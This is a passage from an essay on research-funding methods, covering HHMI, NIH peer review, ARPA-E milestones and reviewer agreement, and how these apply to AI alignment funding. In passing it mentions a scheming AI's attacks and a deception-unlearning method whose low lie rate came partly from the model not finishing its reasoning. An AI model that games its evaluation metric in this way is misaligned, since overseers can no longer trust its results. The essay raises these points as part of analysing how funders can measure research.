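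They combined this weighting with difference-in-differences, which compares how much each group changed. Suppose HHMI scientists went from two highly cited papers a year to four, while similar prize winners went from two to three. This method would attribute one of the two extra papers to HHMI, since the prize winners' improvement suggests the other would have come anyway.

In Azoulay and colleagues' preferred estimates, an HHMI appointment increased the number of papers a scientist published by 39% and the number among the most-cited 1% by 96%. It also increased the number of flops by 35%, where a flop is a paper with fewer citations, allowing for its age, than the scientist's least-cited paper from before the appointment. HHMI investigators also changed research topics more, and a wider range of journals cited their work.

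The researchers took the extra flops as a sign that HHMI investigators were taking bigger risks, as Manso's theory predicts. But the investigators were also publishing 39% more papers overall, so the share that flopped hardly changed. Their number of top papers rose much more than their total output did. Their change of topics is better evidence of exploration than the flops.

### How much of the difference was due to the funding?

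HHMI may simply have picked better scientists. Its investigators already had 2.28 times as many top-1% papers on average as the control group before their appointments, according to a critique by Nintil. Weighting can correct for differences in the data, but HHMI also interviewed candidates and could have noticed talent that didn't show up in their publication records. The researchers' statistical model explained only 16% of the variation in who won an appointment.

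Nintil compares the control group to investment managers chosen for their recent returns. Some are skilled and others have been lucky, and the lucky ones do worse afterwards. If HHMI's interviewers could tell skill from luck, its investigators would outperform the control group even if the funding had no effect. The control group's output of top papers did decline in later years, as this explanation predicts.

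Azoulay and colleagues answered part of this objection. They asked senior HHMI staff what they looked for in scientists and included measures of those qualities in the model. They found that the two groups had worked on similarly novel topics before the appointments, so HHMI hadn't obviously selected people who were already exploring. Universities also nominated the scientists, who couldn't apply themselves. Nintil replies that universities would have known what kind of scientist HHMI liked. Azoulay and colleagues concede that they can't rule out that HHMI's judges were good at spotting people about to branch out.

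The size of the effect also depends on the method. A simpler difference-in-differences estimate put the increase in top-1% papers at 43% rather than 96%. The researchers acknowledged that the method behind the larger figure was more vulnerable to existing differences in the groups' career trajectories. A 43% increase would still be impressive, but funders shouldn't plan on the larger figure.

The study is also old. It had to use data on scientists from the 1990s so that their work had time to accumulate citations, and NIH has changed since then. Azoulay and colleagues described a typical R01, NIH's standard research grant, as lasting three years. Nintil found that fewer than 10% now last three years or less and that most last about five. HHMI's terms have also grown, from five years to seven, so an HHMI term is still only about two years longer than a typical R01.

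HHMI's appointments brought money and prestige as well as freedom. Prestige might attract citations to work that is no better than before, but it is less clear why it would make scientists change topics, so the results on topics suggest that prestige isn't the whole explanation. Money is a stronger alternative explanation because a richer laboratory can afford more projects, and the comparison can't separate the effect of more money from the effect of more lenient reviews.

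NIH's Pioneer Award gives selected scientists about $700,000 a year for up to five years and asks for only a broad description of their plans. In an evaluation of 35 early winners, which Nintil reviews, 94 experts rated highly cited papers by the winners and several comparison groups. They rated the winners' papers well above those of similar scientists with ordinary NIH grants, and close to those of HHMI investigators. But if NIH had spent the same money on randomly chosen ordinary grants, it could have expected about twice as many papers and usually more total citations. A funder who wants a few exceptional papers might still prefer the Pioneer Award, although the evaluation didn't compare the number of exceptional papers per dollar.

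Pioneers had much shorter support than HHMI investigators but did almost as well, which weakens the case for funding people for 15 years or more. The award also made less difference than a list of its winners' discoveries would suggest, because 80% of unsuccessful applicants carried out at least part of their proposed research anyway, and 24% carried out all of it.

Nobody has shown that HHMI's approach would work on a large scale. Nintil reports that HHMI has about 250 investigators, all chosen from a small elite, and that Azoulay himself is unsure how far the model can expand. A lenient first review wastes little money when almost everyone under review is outstanding, but a funder that has to accept weaker candidates will give a second term to more people who will never produce much.

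Other approaches, including that of the American energy research agency ARPA-E, treat early stopping as an advantage. A model by Vilkkumaa and colleagues supports starting many projects and quickly dropping the unpromising ones. Nintil objects that researchers choose what to propose based on how they expect funders to behave, so they may never propose projects that need ten years if they expect funding to be cut early.

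### Do reviewers penalise risk?

NIH reviewers famously rejected a risky idea from Mario Capecchi. In the late 1970s, Capecchi was injecting DNA into mammalian cells. He noticed that the cells joined the injected copies end to end, and showed that they did this using machinery that matches similar stretches of DNA. If that machinery would also match injected DNA to a cell's own genes, he could alter any gene he chose.

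In *Gene Targeting*, Capecchi recalls asking NIH in 1980 to fund a test of whether injected DNA could find its matching sequence. The reviewers rejected that part of his application because they thought a match was very unlikely. He went ahead anyway, using an experiment that could detect even very rare successes, and by 1984 he knew the method worked. When he applied again, the new review began, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice."

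The reviewers were right that the method would rarely succeed in any one cell. Later experiments on mouse stem cells produced only about one correct insertion for every thousand random ones. But researchers could pick out the rare cells in which the method had worked and breed mice from them, so the reviewers were wrong to conclude that the research wasn't worth doing.

Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, looked for the same tendency in 103,164 periods of R01 funding that began between 1980 and 2015. NIH renewed 45% of them. The researchers had no direct measure of risk, so they used four proxies based on the papers each grant had produced. They then compared the riskiest and safest tenths on each, adjusting for the scientist's record, the institution and the field:

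| Proxy for risk | What it measures | How much lower the renewal rate was for the riskiest tenth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Extreme outcomes | Gap in citations between the grant's most and least successful papers | 9.5 percentage points |
| Disruption | Whether later papers cite the work without citing what it built on | 11.1 points |
| Pivoting | Combinations of topics new to that scientist | 6.9 points |
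| Standing out | Combinations of topics that other grantees in the field weren't studying | 4.0 points |

Novelty had the opposite effect. Grants that combined topics in ways new to all of biomedicine were renewed more often. This difference makes sense because a new idea can be easy to test. When Barry Marshall and Robin Warren proposed that bacteria cause stomach ulcers, most doctors disagreed, but checking patients for the bacteria was fairly straightforward. A funder can therefore support plenty of original work and still avoid projects that are likely to fail.

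These results are correlations. Azoulay and Greenblatt could see only grants that NIH had already funded once, and couldn't distinguish scientists who failed to win renewal from those who never applied. The proxies are also imperfect, since a grant that produced one famous paper and one uncited paper may have funded risky research, or the uncited paper may just have been bad. On the disruption measure, most of the gap in renewal rates came from unusually high rates for the least disruptive work, rather than unusually low rates for the most disruptive.

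Reviewers should sometimes reject risky projects, so a penalty for risk isn't necessarily a mistake. But Azoulay and Greenblatt give two reasons to think NIH's penalty is too large. First, it was generally larger for new investigators and in newer areas of research, where reviewers know least about what might work and a trial would be most informative, though some of these differences were too imprecise to be sure of. Second, if reviewers held risky grants to a higher standard, the ones they renewed should do better afterwards. Patents did cite the renewed risky grants more often than other renewed grants on all four proxies for risk, although the result for the extreme-outcomes proxy reversed once the researchers adjusted for the papers from the earlier grant.

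The scientists in the study also had good reason to be cautious. Even when reviewers had approved a plan to move into a new area, the scientists who carried it out were less likely to win renewal. Azoulay and Greenblatt note that a bold project that fails can look the same as a poor idea, because both may end without a paper or a patent. To treat the two differently, a funder has to know why the project failed.

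### What carries over to alignment

Most of the evidence about HHMI and NIH comes from citations, but these are a weak measure of alignment research because they count how often other researchers use a paper. A technique that makes today's chatbots more helpful could collect thousands of citations without helping to control a system that can outwit its overseers.

Citation counts can also understate the value of useful failures. The flaw that Beth Barnes found in the original rules for AI debate was a setback for the method, but it showed later researchers what they had to fix. A funder could follow HHMI in asking reviewers to read a few pieces of work that the researcher has chosen, and could allow one of them to be a negative result. This would require reviewers who can tell an informative failure from a poor idea.

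Funders could also copy HHMI's lenient first review. Manso's model suggests that if researchers expect only successes to count, Coefficient Giving's emphasis on recent work at renewal will push them towards safe projects. Coefficient Giving could reduce this pressure by promising that a well-explained failure won't end support for someone with a better idea to try next. Newcomers may need this promise most, since NIH's penalty for risk was generally largest for them. But HHMI offered leniency to scientists with outstanding records, and its results don't show how well it would work for people who haven't produced anything yet.

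Manso's model also assumes that people can recognise a success. Suppose the new method in the earlier example has the same chances as before, but researchers and funders judge each result correctly only 70% of the time. After one apparent success, the new method's chance of succeeding next time is 48%, still below the known method's 50%. Over four rounds, exploring yields about 1.91 successes rather than 2.06, so it is no longer worthwhile. It takes ten rounds for exploring to yield more successes than the known method. If each round were a two-year grant, poor feedback would stretch the wait from eight years to twenty. A funder who expects very powerful AI sooner than that may gain more from paying for better tests of whether a method works than from offering longer grants.

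## When do milestones and early termination work?

The Howard Hughes Medical Institute mostly leaves its scientists alone between reviews. The US government's Advanced Research Projects Agencies (ARPAs) supervise much more closely. Their staff choose the goal, check on each project every three months, and can change or end the project. The Department of Defense created the first ARPA in 1958 and later renamed it DARPA. The Department of Energy's version, ARPA-E, started in 2009. Most of the numerical evidence about the ARPA model comes from ARPA-E because it has let researchers study its internal records.

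### How an ARPA programme runs

ARPAs leave most decisions to programme directors, who are scientists and engineers that join from universities, companies or elsewhere in government for three to five years. At ARPA-E, new directors have three-year terms and spend up to half of that time designing one programme. They hold workshops with researchers, look for a promising area that other funders have neglected, and pitch their idea to colleagues. The National Academies' *An Assessment of ARPA-E* (2017) reports that several former directors said the worst response to a first pitch was for nobody to challenge it.

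Each ARPA-E programme has a technical target. For BEEST, in 2010, it was an electric-car battery costing $250 or less per kilowatt-hour of storage, when lithium-ion batteries typically cost $800 to $1,200. Researchers submit short concept papers, and the agency invites some of them to write full proposals. Outside experts score the proposals, but the programme director decides which to recommend, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees. About 5% of concept papers lead to an award.

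The director and the research team then agree on a budget, a schedule and milestones, including go/no-go milestones that can end the project if missed. Every quarter, the team reports its results and the director rates the project green if it is on track, yellow if it has missed milestones but can recover, and red if it has missed go/no-go milestones and may not recover. The director can extend the project, change its budget, rewrite its milestones or recommend ending it. ARIA, which brought a similar model to Britain, has cancelled a competition within its Safeguarded AI programme.

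Azoulay, who also co-wrote the Howard Hughes study, Fuchs and two colleagues argue in *Funding Breakthrough Research* (2018) that such close supervision need not discourage exploration, because the programme directors do much of the exploring. A director can choose an uncertain area, back several competing methods and accept that some will fail. In Manso's model, the funder sees only results and pays for failure without knowing its cause. A director has less need to do this, because talking to a team every quarter can reveal which method the team tried and why that method failed.

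DARPA itself emphasised milestones and go/no-go reviews in the mid-1970s and the 2000s, but in the 1960s and 1990s it relied mostly on picking the right people. Its most famous success, the computer network that became the internet, began in the 1960s, so that success is poor evidence for strict milestones.

### Which projects ARPA-E chose

The National Academies' committee compared the projects ARPA-E chose with those it would have chosen by funding the proposals with the highest review scores until the money ran out. Under that rule, the agency would not have funded 49% of its projects.

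Goldstein and Kearney (2024), in *Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds*, found that 55% of 165 completed projects in programmes with a specific target had average scores below the cutoff. Among proposals with the same average score, directors tended to choose those that reviewers disagreed about. Directors favoured proposals with at least one enthusiastic reviewer, and a low score from another reviewer did little to deter them.

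The low-scoring projects did about as well as the others at producing papers, patent applications and commercial interest. This is some evidence that the directors judged well, but nobody knows how the high-scoring proposals they rejected would have done. Early results are also weak evidence about breakthroughs. In Issues in Science and Technology's *Building a Culture of Risk-Taking*, Jennifer Gerbi, ARPA-E's acting director from 2021 to 2023, wrote that measurable impact might take 20 years or more.

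ARPA-E projects were also five times as likely as those in the Energy Department's other research programmes to produce both a patent and a scientific paper, according to the think tank ITIF (2018). But most of those programmes fund either basic science or applied engineering, whereas ARPA-E works between the two, so the comparison can't show how much the milestones helped.

### How often ARPA-E ended projects

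Counting each project once per quarter, directors gave green ratings 55% of the time, yellow 38% and red 7%. The National Academies' committee also calculated how ratings changed from one quarter to the next:

| Rating this quarter | Red next quarter | Yellow next quarter | Green next quarter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 66% | 29% | 5% |
| Yellow | 8% | 71% | 21% |
| Green | 1% | 21% | 78% |

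A red project had only a 5% chance of being green three months later, but if each rating depended only on the previous one, about 28% of red projects would be green after a year and 26% would be red. A funder who ended every project at its first red rating would therefore lose some that could have recovered. The true recovery rate could be lower, because ARPA-E ended some of the worst projects, which then dropped out of the figures. A project can also turn green because its director has made the milestones easier.

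About 39% of projects had at least one red quarter, but ARPA-E ended only 25 of 440 completed projects early, or about 6%. (Elsewhere the assessment counts only 234 completed projects, which would make the share 11%.) All but three of the projects ended early were red in their final quarter.

Directors revised projects much more often than they ended them. At least 45% of projects had a milestone added or deleted, and 17% had one added or deleted in at least a quarter of the periods measured. These figures undercount revisions because the agency's database didn't separately record changes to a milestone's target or due date. A director might lower the target, allow more time or drop the milestone if a team missed it because it was too ambitious, and might make the next one harder if the team met it easily. On average, projects gained half a year and $200,000.

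Revising milestones this often could be a sign of drift. The nuclear-powered aircraft programme also kept changing its goals, and nobody had to explain why the old ones had failed. ARPA-E's projects were at least short, lasting less than three years on average, and each served a programme with its own target. But the agency didn't systematically record why milestones changed, so an outsider can't tell whether a director was responding to new evidence or lowering the standard.

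*Know when to fold 'em* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2020) found that staff changed projects more in response to poor performance than to strong performance. Projects that had their time or money cut were less likely to produce early results than projects that ended up a similar size without being cut. This may be because directors cut the right projects, but the cuts may also have disrupted projects that were going well. The comparison doesn't show how many of the cancelled projects would eventually have paid off.

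Ending a project can be awkward for the director as well as the team. Gerbi points out that the project's leader may be the director's peer or a possible future employer. ARPA-E gives directors a reason to do it anyway by letting them move the money to more promising projects. Funders of alignment research could use the same incentive, because the field is small and funders and researchers often know each other.

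ARPA-E also offers some evidence that a project doesn't need the same reviewer throughout. About 70% of projects changed director at least once, and the National Academies' committee found no sign that this harmed them. Written milestones, quarterly reports, and technical contractors whose job includes smoothing the handover may have made the changes easier. By contrast, the reviewers of the nuclear-powered aircraft had mostly relied on short visits and briefings.

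### A speech programme that met its targets

DARPA's Speech Understanding Research programme shows that a project can meet demanding targets and still lose its funding. Lawrence Roberts, who ran the agency's computing office, started the programme in 1971 with $3 million a year for five years, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). He planned a second five-year project to follow it. Roberts went ahead against the advice of a committee chaired by John Pierce, who had also chaired ALPAC. Roberts recalled Pierce saying it would be impossible to make a computer understand human speech.

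Roberts wanted a system that could understand 10,000 words spoken by anyone. His advisers recommended a smaller goal, which was for a system to understand continuous speech from many speakers, with a 1,000-word vocabulary, by 1976. It had to get the meaning right more than 90% of the time and use no more than about 300 million computer instructions per second of speech.

Raj Reddy, who led the work at Carnegie Mellon University, explains in *Multi-System Approach to Speech Understanding* that the group built several "throw-away" systems to learn from rather than a single carefully designed one. Hearsay-I, demonstrated in 1972, made errors in 69% of sentences across a range of tasks. Dragon followed in 1974 and reduced this to 51%, but ran five to ten times more slowly. The group combined ideas from both in Harpy.

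In September 1976 Harpy, a speech understanding system from a DARPA programme, used a 1,011-word vocabulary to search for documents. It got the meaning wrong 5% of the time and needed about a tenth of the computing allowed. The programme's steering committee reported in *Speech understanding systems* (1977) that Harpy accepted speech from five speakers and got 91% of sentences right. Reddy called the programme one of the few cases in AI research where a five-year prediction had come true on time and within budget. DARPA still ended the programme and didn't fund the follow-on.

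Some of DARPA's own managers thought the programme had failed, partly because nobody had settled the details of the tests at the start. These details can matter a lot. Reddy's group tested another system, Hearsay-II, on the same vocabulary with two grammars, which determined what sentences people could say. The system misunderstood 16% of sentences with the simpler grammar and 26% with the more complex one. A target that specifies the number of words but not the grammar can therefore be much easier or harder than intended. People could also disagree about whether five speakers counted as "many".

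J.C.R. Licklider, who had also run the computing office, thought that the programme had met its main objectives but hadn't produced an impressive enough device. If he was right, DARPA had set targets only for accuracy and speed, but also wanted something it could show people. Mark Stefik, an AI researcher, concluded instead that imposing short-term goals on such an undeveloped field was dangerous.

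The target was also a poor guide to which method would work best in the long run. Dragon used a hidden Markov model, a statistical method for finding the sequence of words most likely to have produced a set of sounds. Harpy borrowed much of Dragon's design but left out some of its probabilities. Yet James and Janet Baker, two of the researchers behind the statistical approach, later founded Dragon Systems, which was selling the leading commercial speech-recognition program by the late 1990s. A manager who judged projects by speed in 1974 might have ended Dragon, the project that turned out to matter most.

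DARPA returned to speech recognition on a large scale in 1984, and this time it agreed on the tests with researchers beforehand. Annual evaluations helped everyone adopt the best techniques quickly, though they may also have discouraged researchers from trying different ones. IBM and others had kept working on the problem during the gap in DARPA's support, which reduced the damage. An alignment funder who is the only supporter of a line of research can't count on others to continue the work if it stops funding it.

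### When a milestone is informative

A go/no-go milestone is useful if good projects are much more likely to pass it than bad ones. Suppose a funder starts 100 three-year projects costing $1 million a year each, and 10 of them would succeed if they ran to the end. The funder stops every project that misses a milestone at the end of the first year. With an informative milestone, 90% of the good projects and 30% of the bad ones might pass. With a weak one, 60% of the good projects and 50% of the bad ones might pass.

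| Rule | Projects continued after year one | Total cost | Successes | Cost per success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No milestone | 100 | $300M | 10 | $30M |
| Informative milestone | 36 | $172M | 9 | $19M |
| Weak milestone | 51 | $202M | 6 | $34M |

The informative milestone cuts the cost of each success by more than a third. With the weak milestone, each success costs more than it would with no milestone, even though good projects are somewhat more likely than bad ones to pass it.

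Azoulay and colleagues argue that the ARPA model needs a mission with quantifiable goals and trackable milestones. They think a US programme to revolutionise understanding of the human brain may be a poor fit, because nobody can practically measure how well scientists understand the brain, and that basic research generally fits badly for the same reason. The model suits existing technologies that have received little attention and could still improve a lot.

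These are expert judgements rather than experimental results, and all four researchers had worked on the National Academies' assessment. LIGO also suggests that whether people can measure progress matters more than whether the research is basic or applied. LIGO was basic physics, but its researchers could calculate how far away their detectors could pick up a signal.

ARPA-E's battery target had another advantage, which was that people understood how the number related to the payoff. A much cheaper battery makes electric cars more competitive. In alignment, nobody knows how rarely today's models would have to lie for the same training method to make a much more capable system safe. Different kinds of alignment research therefore meet Azoulay and colleagues' condition to different degrees:

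| Kind of research | A goal people could track | How well it fits |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tools for machine-checked proofs | The size of program a tool can verify, and the cost | Well |
| Tests and datasets | The share of wrong entries in the answer key | Well for accuracy, but not for predicting how future systems behave |
| Training methods and lie detectors for current models | The rate of lies, or the share of lies caught | Easy to measure, but the results may not carry over to stronger models |
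| Mathematical theory, such as work on debate | A proof or refutation of a stated claim | Easy to check but hard to schedule |
| Conceptual work, such as defining what it means for an AI to have a goal | No agreed measure | Badly |

A funder could manage the first two kinds of work much as ARPA-E manages battery projects. For example, it could require a team to reduce the error rate in a lie-detection dataset to below 5% within six months, as judged by people outside the team.

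Training methods are more likely to mislead a funder because they produce convenient numbers. One variant of the method for unlearning deception had a low lie rate partly because the model often didn't finish its reasoning. A funder could guard against this by agreeing on the test in advance, requiring the model to remain useful, and keeping some test questions secret. Even then, passing would be good evidence only about models similar to those tested.

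Theory has the opposite problem. A correct proof is strong evidence for exactly what it proves, but nobody can say when it will arrive. If a funder in 2018 had demanded a proof by 2021 that debate works with realistic computing power, the project would have missed its milestone. Researchers didn't release the first partial solution until November 2023, and they published it at a conference in 2024.

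### Milestones for learning

A funder can avoid some of these problems by asking a team to answer a question rather than achieve a result. ARPA-E's staff do something like this when a team misses a milestone: they try to find out what the team has learned. Gerbi goes further, arguing that good evidence of a dead end is a useful result and that a project fails only if nobody shares its findings. After DARPA's speech programme ended, Marvin Denicoff of the Office of Naval Research persuaded DARPA to pay for a study of what had and hadn't worked.

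In 2018, a funder of research on debate could have given researchers two years to show either that the method works for debaters with ordinary computing power or that a dishonest debater can exploit it. Beth Barnes's discovery of such an exploit in 2020 would have met this milestone, and for the next one the funder could have asked for rules that prevented the problem. The wording of milestones would matter for a scheme like the Alignment Project, which pays grantees based on reports on their milestones, because a team that carefully refutes its own idea should still get paid.

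The danger is that almost any team can claim to have learned something. Engineers on the nuclear-powered aircraft programme learned a lot about reactors, and about how tyres withstand radiation. Before the work begins, a funder could guard against this by writing down how it would respond to each likely result. For example, if a lie detector fails on a larger model, the funder might pay for one attempt to fix it and then stop. A milestone can't stop a project from drifting if the funder would continue it whatever the result.

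Some questions may also have no answer by the due date. After two years a mathematician may have neither a proof nor a counterexample, only partial results that could turn out very valuable or worthless. The funder then needs someone who understands the work well enough to judge those results. Azoulay and colleagues suspect that the parts of the ARPA model work best together, so a funder who copies the milestones without hiring expert programme directors may benefit little from them.

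## How well can experts pick promising research?

A programme director can talk to a team every quarter, but a funder choosing new projects usually has only written proposals and experts' opinions of them. Most evidence on how well experts judge proposals comes from the National Institutes of Health (NIH).

### Do better scores predict better research?

Panels of scientists score each NIH application, and the agency funds proposals in order of score until the year's budget runs out, according to Boston University's *Does Peer Review Really Work?* In *Big names or big ideas*, Li and Agha (2015) compared the review scores of more than 130,000 R01 grants that NIH funded between 1980 and 2008 with the papers, citations and patents each grant produced. The scores are percentiles, and lower is better, so a score of 10 puts an application in the best tenth.

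Grants that reviewers scored about 10 points worse were associated with 15% fewer citations. Science News' *A peer-reviewed study finds value in peer-reviewed research* adds that these grants were 19% less likely to produce a high-impact paper and 14% less likely to produce a patent. The pattern persisted when Li and Agha adjusted for each scientist's publications, earlier grants, institution and career stage, so the reviewers seem to have noticed something that a CV doesn't show, rather than just backing famous people.

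NIH peer reviewers were less good at ranking the best applications. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* (2016) reanalysed the 102,740 grants with percentile scores of 20 or better, and found that the scores poorly predicted which would be most productive. This is a problem for any funder that can afford only a fraction of the good proposals it receives.

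*Examining the Predictive Validity of NIH Peer Review Scores* (Lindner and Nakamura, 2015) doubts that such data can test reviewers at all. NIH funds few applications with bad scores, and its staff pick those few for particular reasons, so they aren't typical. Staff also ask applicants to fix problems that reviewers found, so the score describes a different project from the one NIH funds. Citations are also a poor measure of scientific value. For a clean test, NIH would have to fund a random selection of applications with bad scores.

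### Why reviewers disagree about the same proposal

Pier and colleagues (2018), in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications*, gave 25 real cancer research applications to 43 reviewers. NIH had funded 16 at the first attempt and the other nine after revision. Two reviewers' initial scores for the same application were, on average, no closer than scores for two different applications, so an application's score depended more on the reviewer than on the proposed research.

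This result and Li and Agha's can both be true, even though they seem to conflict. Suppose that, across all applications, the variance (a measure of spread) of reviewers' errors is four times the variance of real quality. Two reviewers' scores would then have a correlation of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. Among the best applications, the variance of real quality might be only a fifth as large, and the correlation would fall to 0.2/(0.2 + 4), or about 0.05. A correlation that weak would be impossible to distinguish from zero with 25 applications, all good enough for NIH to fund eventually, but it would be obvious in 130,000 grants.

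Pier and colleagues also looked at individual scores from before any discussion, whereas Li and Agha used the scores of whole panels. Averaging cancels some of the reviewers' errors. In the example, if those errors were independent, the average scores of two separate groups of four reviewers would correlate at 0.5 across all applications.

Reviewers share biases, so some of their errors aren't independent. In *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, Boudreau and colleagues (2016) randomly assigned 142 experts to 150 proposals at an American medical school and collected 2,130 scores. The experts gave lower scores to highly novel proposals and to proposals close to their own field. Because the assignment was random, harsh reviewers couldn't have chosen the novel proposals.

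The result on novelty differs from what Azoulay and Greenblatt found at NIH, where grants for work that was new to all of biomedicine won renewal more often. One possible reason is that reviewers of a renewal can see what the first grant produced, while the medical school's reviewers had only a plan. If so, a funder should worry most about bias against novelty when making first grants.

Reviewers' harshness towards their own field makes scores hard to compare in a small field like alignment. If debate specialists review debate proposals and interpretability specialists review interpretability proposals, both may get low scores, and a proposal that happens to go to outsiders will look better than it is. The specialists may be right about the flaws they see, but a funder can at least send every proposal to a similar mix of insiders and outsiders before comparing scores.

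### Why most approved projects can still be bad

Even a fairly accurate reviewer will approve mostly bad projects if good ones are rare. Suppose 10 of 100 projects are good, and a reviewer approves 75% of the good ones and 25% of the bad ones. On average, the reviewer approves 7.5 good projects and 22.5 bad ones, so only a quarter of the approved projects are good, though that is still better than the tenth expected from choosing at random.

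A second reviewer with the same accuracy and independent errors would help a lot:

| Verdicts of the two reviewers | Good projects | Bad projects | Share that are good |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both approve | 5.6 | 5.6 | 50% |
| One approves, one rejects | 3.75 | 33.75 | 10% |
| Both reject | 0.6 | 50.6 | 1% |

If the funder backs only projects that both reviewers approve, half of the projects it funds will be good, but it will miss more than four of the ten good ones. Requiring a third reviewer's approval would raise the share of good projects to 75% but cut the number of good projects funded to about four. A funder that expects one success in ten, as in hits-based giving, therefore can't conclude from a string of failures that its reviewers are incompetent.

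### How far alignment experts agree

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) presents a test of whether AI models can judge proposals for AI safety research. Building the test first required finding out how much human experts agree, and that part matters more to a funder.

They began with 93 proposals that researchers at Anthropic, Redwood Research and UK AISI had written for a four-month fellowship. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6 suggested questions that might have motivated these proposals, then wrote 135 new proposals in response to 45 such questions. One question was how to anticipate a scheming AI's attacks that nobody had thought to test for.

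Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience in AI safety scored the new proposals from 1 to 5 and recorded how confident they were. Four researchers read each proposal. They worked alone at first, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Baig and colleagues checked how often each researcher's preference between two proposals matched the preferences of the other pair, who had discussed the proposals separately. Guessing would produce a match about 50% of the time.

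| Researcher's confidence | Agreement before discussion | Agreement after discussion |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weak | 56% | 46% |
| Medium | 49% | 42% |
| Strong | 59% | 68% |
| All | 53% | 49% |

Discussion didn't raise agreement overall. The only preferences clearly better than chance were those a researcher still held with strong confidence after discussion, and these made up less than a fifth of the total. So most of the time, these experts agreed about as little as the cancer reviewers had.

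Recordings of the discussions showed why the researchers disagreed. In 23% of disagreements, they made different predictions, for example about whether a technique would still work in new settings. In 21%, they weighed importance, novelty and ease differently. But 17% happened because someone had misread the proposal, 9% because someone didn't know of relevant earlier work, and 6% because the text confused both readers. A funder could cheaply prevent many of the last three kinds by giving reviewers more time. In the LessWrong discussion of *TASTE*, one commenter calculated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion.

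For the test, Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that one researcher had scored at least two points apart and with strong confidence. They used each proposal in at most ten pairs, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. To estimate how well a human would do, they randomly chose one score for each proposal from the two researchers who hadn't discussed it with the first one. These scores favored the same proposal as the first researcher in 77% of pairs, and in 83% of the 50 pairs where a single other researcher had scored both proposals.

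The 77% applies to cases where at least one expert saw a clear difference. A funder will also have to choose between many proposals that no expert can confidently rank.

### How AI models did on the test

The best model in August, Anthropic's Fable 5, agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time. It scored 48% when it reasoned for less time. The other models scored about 41% or higher, and none was clearly better than guessing. With so few pairs, each score could be off by about ten points, so the ranking of the models is unreliable.

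Some of the models' mistakes had little to do with research. Swapping the order of two proposals could change a model's stated probability by up to 25 percentage points. Models also favoured proposals that answered the original question closely, although they, like the researchers, were told not to focus on this. Fable 5 reached 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so it must have done much worse than chance on the remaining 18.

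### What agreement with experts can show

If a model matched experts' labels as often as other experts do, a funder could use it to initially screen thousands of proposals or to give applicants quick feedback. But this agreement wouldn't establish that the proposals it rated higher were better research.

If two experts each pick the better of two proposals 87% of the time, and their errors are independent, they will agree about 77% of the time (0.87² + 0.13² ≈ 0.77). They would agree just as often if each picked the *worse* proposal 87% of the time. Experts who had learned the same fashions from the same few research groups could do this, and a model with better judgement would then get a low score for disagreeing with them.

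Experts who often disagree can also have some skill. Two independent experts who are each right 62% of the time would agree on only 53% of pairs, which is how often TASTE's researchers agreed before discussion. Coefficient Giving had to interpret mixed opinions like these when it asked experts to review papers by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group known for theoretical work.

*TasteVal* (2026) checks predictions about research against the results of experiments instead of experts' preferences, and the best model beat the human experts on this test. AI models may therefore be good at guessing which experiments will work, even if they are poor at guessing what safety researchers like. *TastyBench* used how quickly papers gather citations, which its creators suspect is a flawed measure. Experiments are a better check, but they can only test predictions on models that exist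 now.

### Funding projects that divide reviewers

One proposed remedy is to let a single enthusiastic reviewer get a project funded, on the theory that experts disagree about breakthroughs but politely approve of mediocre work. In the example with two reviewers, 10% of the projects they disagree about are good, the same as in the whole pool, so disagreement doesn't help identify good projects.

The theory holds only if the best projects are unusually divisive. Suppose each reviewer has a 50% chance of approving a breakthrough. Two reviewers would then disagree about a breakthrough 50% of the time, compared with 37.5% for other projects, so learning that they disagreed would raise the odds that a project is a breakthrough by only a third.

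*Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* (Barnett and colleagues, 2018) looked for this effect in 227 funded applications reviewed by the American Institute of Biological Sciences. Applications with better average scores later earned more citations, but the amount of disagreement did not predict citations. The sample was small for finding something as rare as a breakthrough. ARPA-E's directors often chose projects that divided reviewers, and the low-scoring projects they chose performed well, but the directors could also find out what the reviewers disagreed about.

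In alignment research, how a funder should respond to disagreement between reviewers seems to depend on its cause. If one reviewer misread the proposal, the funder should ask that reviewer to read it again. If they disagree about whether a lie detector will work on a larger model, a small grant to test it may be more useful than another round of reviews.

### Lotteries among the good proposals

In a partial lottery, reviewers reject the weak proposals, sometimes fund a few outstanding ones directly, and choose among the rest at random. This makes the most sense where scores aren't very informative, as seems to be true among NIH's best applications. A lottery also stops reviewers' shared biases, including any against novelty, from deciding the close cases.

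The choice of which proposals go into the draw matters a great deal. Suppose the funder in the earlier example can afford 20 projects. If it funds the 11 that both reviewers approved and draws the other nine from those that only one approved, it can expect about 6.5 good projects. If it holds a lottery among all the projects that at least one reviewer approved, it can expect only 3.8, because projects with two approvals are no more likely to be drawn than projects with one.

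Since 2013, the Health Research Council of New Zealand has used a lottery to award its Explorer grants, which support unconventional ideas. In *The acceptability of using a lottery to allocate research funding*, Liu and colleagues (2020) report that 63% of the applicants they surveyed accepted the method for these grants and 25% opposed it. Only 40% wanted it for other kinds of grant. Most said the lottery hadn't changed how long they spent on their applications, so using one may not save researchers time.

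These answers don't show whether lotteries lead to better research. But a lottery lets a funder measure how much a grant achieves, because only chance separates the winners from the losers. A funder that tracks both groups gets the kind of comparison that the Howard Hughes study had to approximate with statistics. An alignment funder with 30 similar proposals and money for 15 could do this at little cost, though it might need several rounds to learn much from such small numbers.

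### Scoring reviewers' forecasts

When a reviewer calls a project "promising", the prediction is too vague to be proven wrong. A funder could instead ask reviewers for the probability of a checkable outcome, such as a lie detector still catching 80% of lies on the next generation of models, or another group reproducing a result within two years.

The usual measure for such forecasts is the Brier score, which is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), averaged across forecasts. Lower scores are better. A reviewer who says 70% gets 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Reviewers get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe.

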